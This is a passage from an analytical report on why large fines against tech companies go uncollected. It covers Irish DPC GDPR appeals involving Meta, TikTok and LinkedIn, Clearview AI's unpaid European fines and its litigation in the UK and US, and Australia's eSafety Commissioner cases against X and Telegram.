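If the organisation appeals, the case goes to the Circuit Court or the High Court, depending on the size of the fine, and the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. The organisation doesn't need to request this suspension or show that it is likely to win. Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated* notes that TikTok's fine was suspended automatically once proceedings began. The unpaid total therefore does not show that Meta or Google is testing the DPC's resolve.

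In a 2026 ruling on LinkedIn's €310 million fine, the High Court judge Nessa Cahill held that a court hearing an appeal against a fine can replace the DPC's decision with its own and may admit new evidence, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*. LinkedIn had argued for a single appeal covering everything, but Cahill held that a company must appeal against the finding of infringement under a different section of the Act. In October 2026, two years after the fine, the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on these questions, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

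A company can also go to court before it is fined. Meta challenged a preliminary draft decision in the High Court after the draft proposed fines of up to €430 million. The case began with one man's complaint in 2018. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reported that the court rejected the challenge in May 2026.

### Why the oldest appeals have lasted so long

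The table below lists the five oldest fines above €100 million and their age in early December 2026. None of the companies listed had paid by September 2026.

| Company or service | Decision | Fine | Time since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | August 2021 | €225 million | 5 years 3 months |
| Instagram | September 2022 | €405 million | 4 years 3 months |
| Meta (dataset inquiry) | November 2022 | €265 million | 4 years |
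| Facebook and Instagram | December 2022 | €390 million | 3 years 11 months |
| Meta (data transfers to the US) | May 2023 | €1,200 million | 3 years 6 months |

At the 10% discount rate used in the earlier example, a €225 million fine delayed by five years and three months costs a company about €133 million in 2021 money, assuming no interest accrues.

Much of the delay goes back to WhatsApp's challenge to the European board. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the board's decision, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, ruling that the company could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed this ruling, allowing WhatsApp to sue, and sent the case back. More than four years after the fine, the General Court still had to rule on whether WhatsApp broke the law.

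The High Court adjourned Meta's appeal against the €265 million fine until the WhatsApp litigation ends, according to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines*. The DPC came to agree that the Irish court could not decide some of the issues before then. The judge also declined to split the trial, because that would not have given the DPC's decision legal effect any sooner and might have led to more appeals. A company benefits equally from this kind of delay whether its own case is weak or strong.

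The companies' objections are substantive as well as procedural. The Irish Times' *Meta alleges DPC's €405m Instagram fine is unconstitutional* (2023) reported Meta's argument that the fine was a criminal sanction, and that by imposing it the DPC exercised a judicial power the Irish Constitution does not allow it. LinkedIn made a similar argument about its own fine. The Irish Times' *LinkedIn claims data watchdog's €310m fine is 'penal' sanction* (2024) reported the company's claim that the size of the fine entitled it to a fair and public hearing before an independent tribunal. The objection is serious because a regulator that investigates a company, finds it at fault and fines it hundreds of millions of euros does work that many legal systems divide between a prosecutor and a court. Requiring a judge to confirm every fine partly answers the objection, but it also delays collection for years.

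### Whether the unpaid total shows weak enforcement

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) may still collect its unpaid fines, although it looks weak for having collected only half a percent of what it has imposed and no fine above €17 million. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* reports that the DPC, when asked, said none of the fines were uncollectable. That is plausible, because the companies have Irish subsidiaries with large revenues and, unlike a website run from abroad, cannot easily leave. TikTok also seems to expect to pay. Its Irish arm has raised its legal provisions to more than €900 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026), and accountants generally make a provision only when payment is more likely than not. TikTok's two Irish fines total €875 million, although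 the provisions may also cover other disputes.

Large fines are sometimes upheld after very long appeals. In July 2026 the EU's top court dismissed Google's case against a €4.1 billion antitrust fine over its Android operating system, eight years after the European Commission imposed it, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). That was a competition case, so different rules applied, including on what a company must do about the money while it appeals.

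In the largest GDPR appeal to finish so far, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon on 12 March 2026. The country's regulator, the CNPD, had imposed the fine in 2021 over targeted advertising. Amazon appealed that October, and the first hearing came more than two years later, in January 2024, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon’s €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*. A lower court had rejected the appeal in March 2025.

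The CNPD (2026) reported that the court confirmed its central finding, that Amazon had no valid legal basis for the processing, but annulled the fine because the Court of Justice had developed its case law after the 2021 decision. The regulator now has to consider whether Amazon was at least negligent. An Amazon spokesman, quoted by Chronicle.lu (2026), said the court had "recognised our position", while the CNPD said it had endorsed the regulator's approach "almost in its entirety". The CNPD's account is more accurate about the conduct and Amazon's about the fine. Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) noted that the regulator must reassess the case, so a new fine is possible.

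The Amazon ruling suggests a drawback of slow appeals that the earlier formula leaves out. The longer a case lasts, the more likely the law is to change before it ends, and a regulator can lose a fine over a test it could not have applied at the time. Two finished cases, one of them from another field of law, are far too few to estimate the chance that the Irish fines will survive. For now, companies have little idea how much they will eventually pay, though they can be sure of the delay.

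### Orders that change what a company does

GDPR decisions usually combine a fine for past violations with an order to bring the processing into compliance. The order can matter more, because it determines how long the company keeps gaining from the breach. If the hypothetical firm in the previous section obeys an order after six months and continues to appeal only the fine, its gain falls from €360 million to €60 million. That is less than its expected penalty, so defiance is no longer profitable. An uncollected fine then weakens deterrence much less.

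Amazon's case partly fits this. The CNPD backed its order with a periodic penalty of €746,000 a day, which would have matched the fine after 1,000 days, but the appeal suspended both the order and the penalty. Amazon complied anyway before the final hearing in January 2026, so the court had nothing left to decide on that point. The regulator got the change it wanted without collecting any money, but it may have waited more than four years, and Amazon may have changed its advertising for other reasons.

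LinkedIn moved sooner, saying after the October 2024 decision that it was working to bring its advertising practices into line by the deadline, though it maintained that it had been complying with the GDPR. The September 2026 decision against Google also came with a six-month deadline, but a Google spokesperson told the Irish Examiner that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). If Google is right, the order may require few further changes.

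In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that TikTok had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. It fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to make its processing comply or suspend the data transfers to China. TikTok fought the order. It estimated that suspension could cost it more than €1 billion and force it to relocate thousands of employees. It also said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never provided any.

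An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order of this kind, so TikTok had to ask the High Court for a stay, which it got in November 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*, the stay required TikTok to tell its users about the DPC's decision in plain language and to do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026.

The DPC challenged the stay in the Supreme Court and lost, but the judgment will make future stays harder to get. *Raising the bar*, by the law firm Matheson, explains that a company used to need only an arguable case, but must now show a strong one, meaning a ground likely to succeed at trial, if the order protects a large number of users. Compliance costs that a company can't recover are ordinarily a cost of doing business in a regulated sector, even if a court later quashes the order. The court kept TikTok's stay because the consequences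 of refusing it would have been "immense", the risk to users was not significant, and the appeal had already been heard. The stricter test applies only to orders, so a company that appeals against a fine still doesn't have to show anything.

The appeal had a mixed result in June 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that the High Court upheld the DPC's findings of infringement but cancelled its corrective orders, because the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's own privacy measures made no difference. The DPC must now decide again. Halpin's Reuters report, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, adds that the court dealt with the fine in a separate judgment, which both sides received on 30 June. Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, told Reuters that any new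 sanctions would start the process afresh and that TikTok could appeal again. More than a year after the DPC told TikTok to fix the transfers or stop them, no order requiring this was in force.

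## Clearview AI and fines that cannot be collected abroad

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, appears to have no office, assets or legal representative in the European Union. Four EU regulators fined it between 2022 and 2024. By April 2025 it had paid nothing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. Meta and TikTok, by contrast, may eventually pay their Irish fines because they have subsidiaries and revenue in Ireland.

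Clearview's software copies photographs of people from public websites, including social media, and converts each face into a *facial vector*, a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Hamilton (2026), a US appeals court judge, points out in *In re Clearview AI* that those pages can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics or religion. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images. Police forces value the tool because it finds people who are missing from official records. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the Indiana State Police used a bystander's video to identify a gunman within 20 minutes, although he had no driving licence and no adult arrest record.

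### The European decisions

The *New York Times* revealed Clearview's methods in January 2020, and privacy groups complained to five European regulators in May 2021. The table shows the decisions that followed.

| Country | Date | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy; appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it |
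| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing data on people in Greece and delete it |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis; delete it within two months |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data; appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Comply, or face further penalties that could exceed €5 million |

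France went furthest in pursuing its order. Its regulator, the CNIL, sent Clearview a formal notice in November 2021 and got no reply, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *CNIL fines Clearview AI 20 million euros for unlawful use*. The company then did not attend its sanction hearing. The CNIL's decision gave it two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and on 13 April 2023 the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition* (2023). With this penalty, the EU total is €95.7 million.

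The extra €5.2 million equals 52 days at the daily rate. If the CNIL had let the penalty run until early December 2026, it would have reached about €145 million. That would hardly have mattered to Clearview, because there is almost no chance it will ever have to pay, so its expected penalty stays near zero.

### Clearview's case that European law does not reach it

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to the French fine by saying that the company had no clients or presence in France and was not subject to the GDPR, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, made the same argument against the Dutch fine. But Article 3 of the GDPR covers even companies with no office or customers in the EU if their processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. The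 dispute is about whether building and searching a database of faces counts as monitoring, and Clearview says it does not.

Ton-That also argued that Clearview could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen. The orders protect people in a country whatever their citizenship, but residence is just as hard to tell from a face. Alberta's Court of Appeal treated a similar difficulty as a reason for the law to apply. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020 and argued that Alberta's privacy law no longer covered it. The court rejected that argument on 4 December 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*), partly because of Clearview's earlier sales in the province and partly because the company had built a business that could not avoid collecting Albertans' images. Courts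 in Quebec and British Columbia had ruled against Clearview earlier in the year.

Clearview could have contested jurisdiction in the courts of France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands too. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that helped bring the original complaints, the company challenged none of the EU decisions and appealed only in Britain. Its silence in the EU looks more like a judgement that it had nothing to lose by ignoring the orders. It was evidently not afraid that a reply would concede jurisdiction, since it has contested jurisdiction in London and Alberta.

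### Why the fines stop at the border

Solomon found that the Greek regulator had trouble even delivering its decision. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve the papers, but no Clearview representative came to receive them, according to an internal document from September 2024. Italy also got no response when it tried through its own consulate. Italy's state lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm.

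Delivery would not have solved the larger problem of enforcing the fines abroad. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board warned that GDPR fines may be unenforceable there because many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties. It classed these penalties as matters of public law, which states do not usually enforce for one another without a treaty, and no such treaty exists here. The study suggested formal agreements between regulators as a stopgap. The CNIL has reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission, whose help would be voluntary.

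The Greek regulator knew it was unlikely to collect its fine from Clearview AI. It considered a reprimand but chose the €20 million maximum for its symbolic weight, two officials told Solomon. "We don't expect to get the payment," one of them said. Such a fine may inform the public and warn companies that have European assets, but it could embolden companies without them, which can see Clearview go unpunished. Privacy experts told Solomon that PimEyes, another face search service, also claims to be beyond the reach of EU enforcement. PimEyes denies that it processes biometric data.

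Ofcom has the same difficulty with 4chan's unpaid £520,000, which is far less than Clearview's fines. But 4chan is more vulnerable to losing market access, because it has British visitors and Ofcom can ask a court to restrict the site. Blocking Clearview's website in Europe would achieve very little, because the company doesn't serve European customers and could keep collecting Europeans' photographs from the internet from its base in New York.

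The Dutch authority therefore targeted potential customers by prohibiting the use of Clearview's services and warning that any Dutch organisation using them could expect a heavy fine. That threat is credible because Dutch organisations have assets in the Netherlands. It helps to keep Clearview out of the Dutch market, but it does not affect the images already in the database.

### The British appeal

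The British case shows how long it can take to establish that a regulator had the power to act. Clearview appealed the Information Commissioner's Office's (ICO) fine and order to the First-tier Tribunal, which ruled for Clearview in October 2023. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the tribunal agreed with the ICO that Clearview's clients were monitoring people's behaviour and that Clearview's own processing was related to that monitoring. The tribunal still held that the ICO lacked jurisdiction, because the clients were foreign governments, whose activities fall outside European law.

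The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed the ruling. Its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), limits the exemption to activities over which EU member states have kept control. A private company is not exempt just because its clients do police or security work. The judges also held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. They sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

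Before that could happen, Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues as described by Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the ICO's side. Clearview denies both that it monitors anyone and that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring. It also argues that services to foreign states fall outside British data protection law. It had based this argument before the Upper Tribunal on *comity*, the respect that courts show to the official acts of other countries. A British regulator could hardly fine an American police force that built the same database itself, so Clearview has some reason to ask why a contractor should be treated differently. Privacy International answers that only governments can claim that protection,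 and that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, four and a half years after the fine. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the order were justified. The ICO would then have to collect the money from a company in New York.

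### What Clearview did in American courts

Clearview behaved differently when a court had power over it. Illinois law lets people sue over the misuse of their biometric data and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Illinois, and the company settled in May 2022, the same month as the British fine. It had to let Illinois residents opt out, and it accepted a permanent injunction against giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law. Since then, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. Hamilton notes that Clearview later extended the opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric privacy laws required it.

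A separate class action on behalf of people whose faces were in the database put the company under more financial pressure. Investment and government contracts dried up during the litigation, according to court papers quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the claimants the value of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. A district court approved the deal in March 2025.

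In July 2026 Hamilton's court threw out the approval of the settlement. Illinois residents were to get ten shares for every one that went to people outside the four favoured states, and nobody had separately represented the people getting one share. The case went back to the district court, so the American claimants have no money yet either, although Clearview's lawyer said the company had begun setting revenue aside.

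The American cases are an imperfect comparison with the European ones because they left Clearview's main business intact. Clearview lost private customers under the ACLU settlement, but the European orders target the database on which the rest of its business depends. Clearview would have had more reason to resist those orders even if European regulators could collect their fines. Hamilton thought the company was unlikely to agree to any settlement that gave up its business model.

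Clearview's finances are a further obstacle to collecting the fines. The retired judge who mediated the class action attested that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". If an American court had enforced all €95.7 million of the EU penalties, it might therefore have bankrupted Clearview and recovered only part of the sum.

### Pursuing the people who run the company

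Regulators and campaigners have begun to look at Clearview's managers, who may have more to lose in Europe than the company does. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the managers personally liable and fine them for directing the violations. According to PPC Land, directors are already personally liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it, fail to do so and consciously accept it. The authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was examining the question, but it has released few details. It also urged lawmakers to consider criminal penalties and ways to enforce EU fines outside the bloc.

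On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add penalties, and Austria has made some violations of data protection law a crime. A conviction could bring prison and personal liability. Prosecutors can also use criminal procedures that work across the EU, so a manager wanted in Austria might be at risk in any member state. They could act when an executive travels to Europe, even if regulators cannot find company property from which to collect a fine.

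Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) treats the case as a test of whether criminal enforcement can succeed where administrative penalties have had limited success. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they can decline. Even a successful prosecution would have little effect on managers who stayed in the United States, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Hamilton observed that objectors to the American settlement had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

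## Australia's eSafety Commissioner against X

X Corp. fought Australia's eSafety Commissioner in court, whereas Clearview AI mostly ignored its European regulators. In 2023, X declined to pay a A$610,500 notice from eSafety. After two rulings that it had to answer eSafety's questions, X agreed in May 2026 to a penalty for the breach that had led to the notice. It did better in two other disputes, one over a video of a stabbing and the other over which safety rules apply to its platform.

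### Thirty-one questions about child abuse material

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the government sets "basic online safety expectations" for social networks, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe. Nobody can sue a company for falling short of them, so the system depends on companies reporting how far they have met them. eSafety can order a company to report, and a court can penalise a company that does not do so properly.

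On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent 31 questions about child sexual abuse material to Twitter, Inc., which then ran the platform. Nine days earlier, eSafety had shared a draft and asked whether Twitter, Inc. was the right company to address, and Twitter confirmed that it was. The answers were due on 29 March, but on 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist.

X submitted the report on the due date, with a covering letter in which it promised to "work as cooperatively as possible". It left five questions blank and answered parts of eleven others incompletely. eSafety sent X a list of the gaps on 6 April, and X filled them on 5 May.

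The infringement notice that followed charged X A$16,500 for each of 37 days. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024), if X had paid within 28 days, it would have admitted nothing and eSafety could not have sued it for a penalty. X asked the court to declare the notice invalid. eSafety cannot collect on an unpaid infringement notice, so in December 2023 it sued X for a penalty.

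### Whether the duty died with Twitter

X mainly argued that eSafety had questioned a company that no longer existed. The Act requires "a person" to comply with a notice. Twitter, Inc. had received this one, and X said the duty to comply had not passed to X Corp. in the merger.

The court had to apply American law because, under an Australian statute, the law of the place where a foreign company was incorporated determines its legal status, and X Corp. is a Nevada company. In Nevada, the company that survives a merger takes on all the "liabilities" of the one that disappears. X's case depended on reading that word narrowly. After hearing evidence on the laws of Nevada and of Delaware, where Twitter had been incorporated, Justice Michael Wheelahan decided in October 2024 that "liabilities" include both debts and a duty to answer a regulator.

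As a fallback, X argued that eSafety had extended the deadline to 5 May by sending follow-up questions, but Wheelahan found that eSafety had allowed no extension. X also pointed out that the infringement notice left out where the breach took place, which the law requires it to state. Wheelahan accepted this but upheld the notice because the omission had not disadvantaged X. On 31 July 2025 a full bench of the Federal Court rejected X's appeal on every ground, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*.

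The merger argument was not frivolous, since it depended on the meaning of one word in a Nevada statute. But a win for X would have shown other companies how to escape an information request by merging into an affiliate before the deadline.

X's challenge also held up the penalty. eSafety had asked the court to hear the two cases together to avoid delay, but in September 2024 the penalty case was on hold until the court had decided X's challenge, according to eSafety's *Statement* on the first day of the hearing. The penalty case reached a hearing in May 2026, nearly ten months after X lost its appeal. The Irish fines show a similar pattern, although there the law itself suspends payment.

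### A penalty close to a low maximum

On 21 May 2026 the two sides asked Wheelahan to approve a settlement. X admitted the breach and agreed to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in this case and in X's two failed challenges. eSafety originally alleged that some answers were also untruthful or inaccurate, but X admitted only that answers were missing or incomplete.

An Australian judge does not have to accept an agreed penalty, but normally should if it is appropriate, because companies are more willing to settle when they can predict the outcome. In the Federal Court's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan tested the agreed penalty against *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Pattinson*, a 2022 decision of the High Court, the country's highest court. *Pattinson* concerned a construction union with a long record of breaking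 workplace law. The High Court held that the main, if not the only, purpose of a civil penalty is to deter further breaches, and that judges need not reserve the maximum for the worst cases. A firm that openly and repeatedly breaks a minor rule can therefore face the maximum if a smaller penalty would not stop it.

*Pattinson* covers both specific deterrence, which discourages the sanctioned firm from breaking the rule again, and general deterrence, which discourages other firms from breaking it. Wheelahan accepted that X needed less specific deterrence than it otherwise would because the breach had been short, Twitter had never received this type of notice before, and answering it took a lot of time and resources. These points justified a penalty A$37,500 below the maximum, which the parties agreed was A$687,500. Wheelahan kept the penalty close to that maximum so that a company of X's size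 would not treat it as "simply a cost of doing business".

The A$650,000 penalty is very small relative to X's revenue. Twitter's revenue was about US$5 billion in 2021, its last full year as a listed company. If X earns half as much now, it takes in the amount of the penalty in less than two hours. Australian revenue may be a fairer comparison, since most of X's revenue comes from elsewhere. If Australia provides 2% of the total, the penalty equals three or four days of X's revenue there.

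Wheelahan could do little about this, because the maximum is set by statute. Press reports had suggested a far larger sum. The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge* mentioned possible fines of A$780,000 for each day without an answer, or about A$29 million over 37 days, but the parties agreed on a maximum for the whole breach.

Becker's theory compares the penalty with the gain from the breach, which is a better test than comparing it with revenue. X's direct gain was probably small. It saved some staff time and delayed a few awkward answers by five weeks, so A$650,000 may well be enough to make X answer the next notice in full. The reasoning is weaker on general deterrence. A company with something serious to hide could gain far more by staying silent than A$687,500, the most a court could order it to pay for one such breach.

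The case took three years, which weakened the penalty further. X must pay A$139,500 more in total than the notice demanded, but it had until July 2026 to do so. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, A$750,000 paid then was worth about A$574,000 in late 2023, less than the original notice. X's own legal fees almost certainly made fighting the more expensive choice, and X ended up making an admission it could have avoided by paying. But a company with a large legal department may not mind the extra legal fees. eSafety also spent public money on three sets of proceedings, and the A$100,000 was only a contribution to its costs.

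### What eSafety gained

The precedent was worth more to eSafety than the money. Companies now know that a merger does not end a duty to answer the regulator, even when the merging companies are both foreign. This matters in an industry where firms often merge and reorganise.

The admission will also count against X in future, because an Australian court setting a penalty under this regime must consider whether a court has already found that the company did something similar. X will no longer be able to say, as it could in 2026, that it is dealing with its first notice of this kind.

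eSafety also got answers to its questions, but it had them by May 2023, before it issued the infringement notice. It obtained them with a follow-up email. The public cannot read the answers in the court file. Wheelahan kept them confidential because they describe how X detects child abuse material and could help offenders avoid detection, and eSafety did not object.

eSafety's next notice to X came in March 2024, when it sent X, Meta, WhatsApp, Google, Reddit and the messaging service Telegram questions about terrorist and violent extremist material. X disputed whether eSafety had the power to ask such questions. According to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings, the tribunal found that it does, as long as the questions relate to the official expectations. *eSafety takes Telegram to Federal Court over pro-terror material's presence* (So, 2026) reports that Telegram was the only company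 to miss the deadline. X therefore answered on time while arguing that it did not have to. That looks much more like a legal dispute than a test of resolve, although X may also have been careful because eSafety was already suing it over the first notice.

### The Wakeley church stabbing

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day eSafety ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. Some other platforms had already deleted their copies after eSafety contacted them.

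X agreed to block the posts for users with Australian internet addresses. eSafety considered this insufficient because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. On 22 April, at eSafety's request, Justice Kennett of the Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from every user in the world within 24 hours. X's barrister had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. Kennett extended the order on 24 April to give X time to prepare its case, and again on 10 May so that he could consider his decision over a weekend.

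On 13 May Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend the injunction again. His reasons, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), favour eSafety on several points. He thought X was unlikely to show that the removal notice was invalid. In his view, the law protects everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs, and deleting the posts would have been reasonable and would not have broken any American law.

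But Kennett held that the Act does not allow eSafety to *require* deletion worldwide. Otherwise an Australian official would decide what people in every other country could see, which would conflict with the principle of comity that Clearview also relied on in London. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order. Kennett wrote that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced" because such orders can bring the justice system into disrepute. eSafety had suggested that even an unenforceable order might deter. Kennett doubted that this could properly justify a temporary order, and added that X's "amenability to education and deterrence might be thought to be open to doubt".

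X seems to have disobeyed a court order while its lawyers argued against extending it, which is the closest it came to open defiance in its Australian cases. The order to hide the posts from everyone had been in force since April, but according to the judgment, Australians with VPNs could still reach them in May. X then won on its main objection, so other companies saw a firm apparently disregard a court order for three weeks without any penalty.

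eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024. In the chain-store model, one visible retreat proves that a regulator is weak. Here the retreat says less about eSafety's resolve, since a judge had just said that it would probably fail at trial. Other platforms learned that blocking a post within Australia may be enough, and that they can decline requests to delete it everywhere. Kennett's reading is only a preliminary one, however, because the case ended before a full trial.

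eSafety also relies on informal requests, and one of these led to a separate dispute. It had alerted X to a post by a user named Baumgarten and asked whether it broke X's own terms of service. A tribunal decided that it could review this alert as though it were an official decision, and eSafety lost its appeal against that ruling. One of the appeal judges still leaned towards the view that eSafety may make such requests. The result adds a possible legal challenge to persuasion, the cheapest step in the enforcement pyramid.

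### X's win over the safety standard

The third dispute between X and eSafety was only about which rules applied. In Australia, industry associations write safety codes for their own parts of the internet, and eSafety can impose a *standard* if it rejects an industry's draft. X follows the code for social media. In December 2024, a standard for messaging services took effect, covering email, chat and online games. eSafety said it applied to X because users can also message one another there.

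Early drafts of the standard would have given each service one set of rules, based on its main function, but eSafety removed that test before issuing the final version. The Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) quotes an internal email explaining that the change would stop "forum shopping", in which companies choose whichever rules suit them. X sued, and on 12 August 2026 Justice Raper ruled that a service cannot be both a social media service and a messaging service under the Act, so the standard does not apply to X.

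Raper rejected the idea that companies could choose their own category, because the Act defines the categories and a court can decide which one fits. eSafety can still impose tougher rules on social media by notifying the industry that its code is deficient, giving it time to fix the problem, and then writing a standard.

The ruling helps any social network with a chat function, since eSafety's guidance had treated them the same way. It also shows why a long record of lawsuits is poor evidence of bad faith, since X had lost to the same regulator three months earlier but was right this time. eSafety had a sensible aim, but it tried to close a loophole by changing a standard when the Act did not give it that power.

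The win may not last. *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a statute passed in November replaces industry codes with a general legal duty.

### Telegram and the price of silence

eSafety sued Telegram in late July 2026. It alleges that the company broke the same messaging standard by failing to detect and remove videos of terrorist attacks, including the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand. Australians visit the service about 1.5 million times a month, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). After a year-long investigation, eSafety claims that some material stayed up for as long as three weeks after Australian users reported it. Telegram rejects the allegations and says it has shut down more than 150,000 "terrorist-related communities" this year.

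The August ruling on X may give Telegram a defence. Telegram offers public channels as well as private messages, so its lawyers could argue that it is mainly a social media service and that eSafety has sued it under the wrong rules. This would be harder for Telegram to argue than it was for X, because both sides in the earlier case accepted that X was a social network. By November the case was still at a preliminary stage, and the court was deciding whose names to keep secret (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*). If eSafety wins, it may have to collect the penalty from a company based in Dubai.

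In 2024, Telegram missed the deadline. It answered on 13 October, 160 days late, and eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$957,780. That is about A$6,000 for each day of delay, compared with A$16,500 a day for X's much shorter delay.

The two cases show a weakness in the law, because a notice will work best on companies that have little to hide. The maximum penalty in the Telegram case is A$54.6 million, about 79 times the maximum for X's incomplete report. A company that thinks only about money would therefore do better to leave out honest answers that would help eSafety prove a breach of a standard, and accept the smaller penalty. Its silence might prompt an investigation, as may have happened to Telegram, but eSafety would then have to gather the evidence itself.

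### Larger penalties and access to internal documents

The Australian government has responded mainly by raising maximum penalties. In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum, from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, for platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding social media accounts. Platforms had removed more than five million accounts, but many children were still using social media, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026).

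| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answers to a transparency notice (X's 2023 breach) | A$687,500 |
| Breaking an industry code or standard | A$54.6 million |
| Failing to keep under-16s from holding accounts | A$49.5 million, or A$99 million under the proposal |
| Breaching the new duty of care | 5% of global turnover |

A higher maximum fine deters companies only if they expect a court to use it. The same bill may do more by giving eSafety the power to demand evidence of what platforms have done. That evidence would include board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). These documents could make it easier to prove a breach and to tell an honest legal mistake from a deliberate test of the regulator.

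X objected that eSafety could demand material about a service that only "may be" covered by the ban, according to *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026). It wanted a clear legal threshold before a regulator could use compulsory powers. This concern is reasonable, given that eSafety had just lost a case over which category X belongs to. But eSafety sometimes needs information about a service to find out whether the ban covers it, and a strict threshold would let a company withhold the evidence that it is covered. The Senate committee backed the bill in August, noting that other Australian regulators have comparable powers, but said that eSafety must use its powers proportionately. X has also argued that the crackdown undermines international law, according to *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law* (iTnews,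 2026).

In November 2026 Parliament went further and passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to prevent foreseeable harm. If X's revenue is about US$2.5 billion, 5% would be US$125 million, more than 250 times the penalty it agreed to in May. Users will also be able to seek damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), so the regulator will no longer be the only party that can sue.

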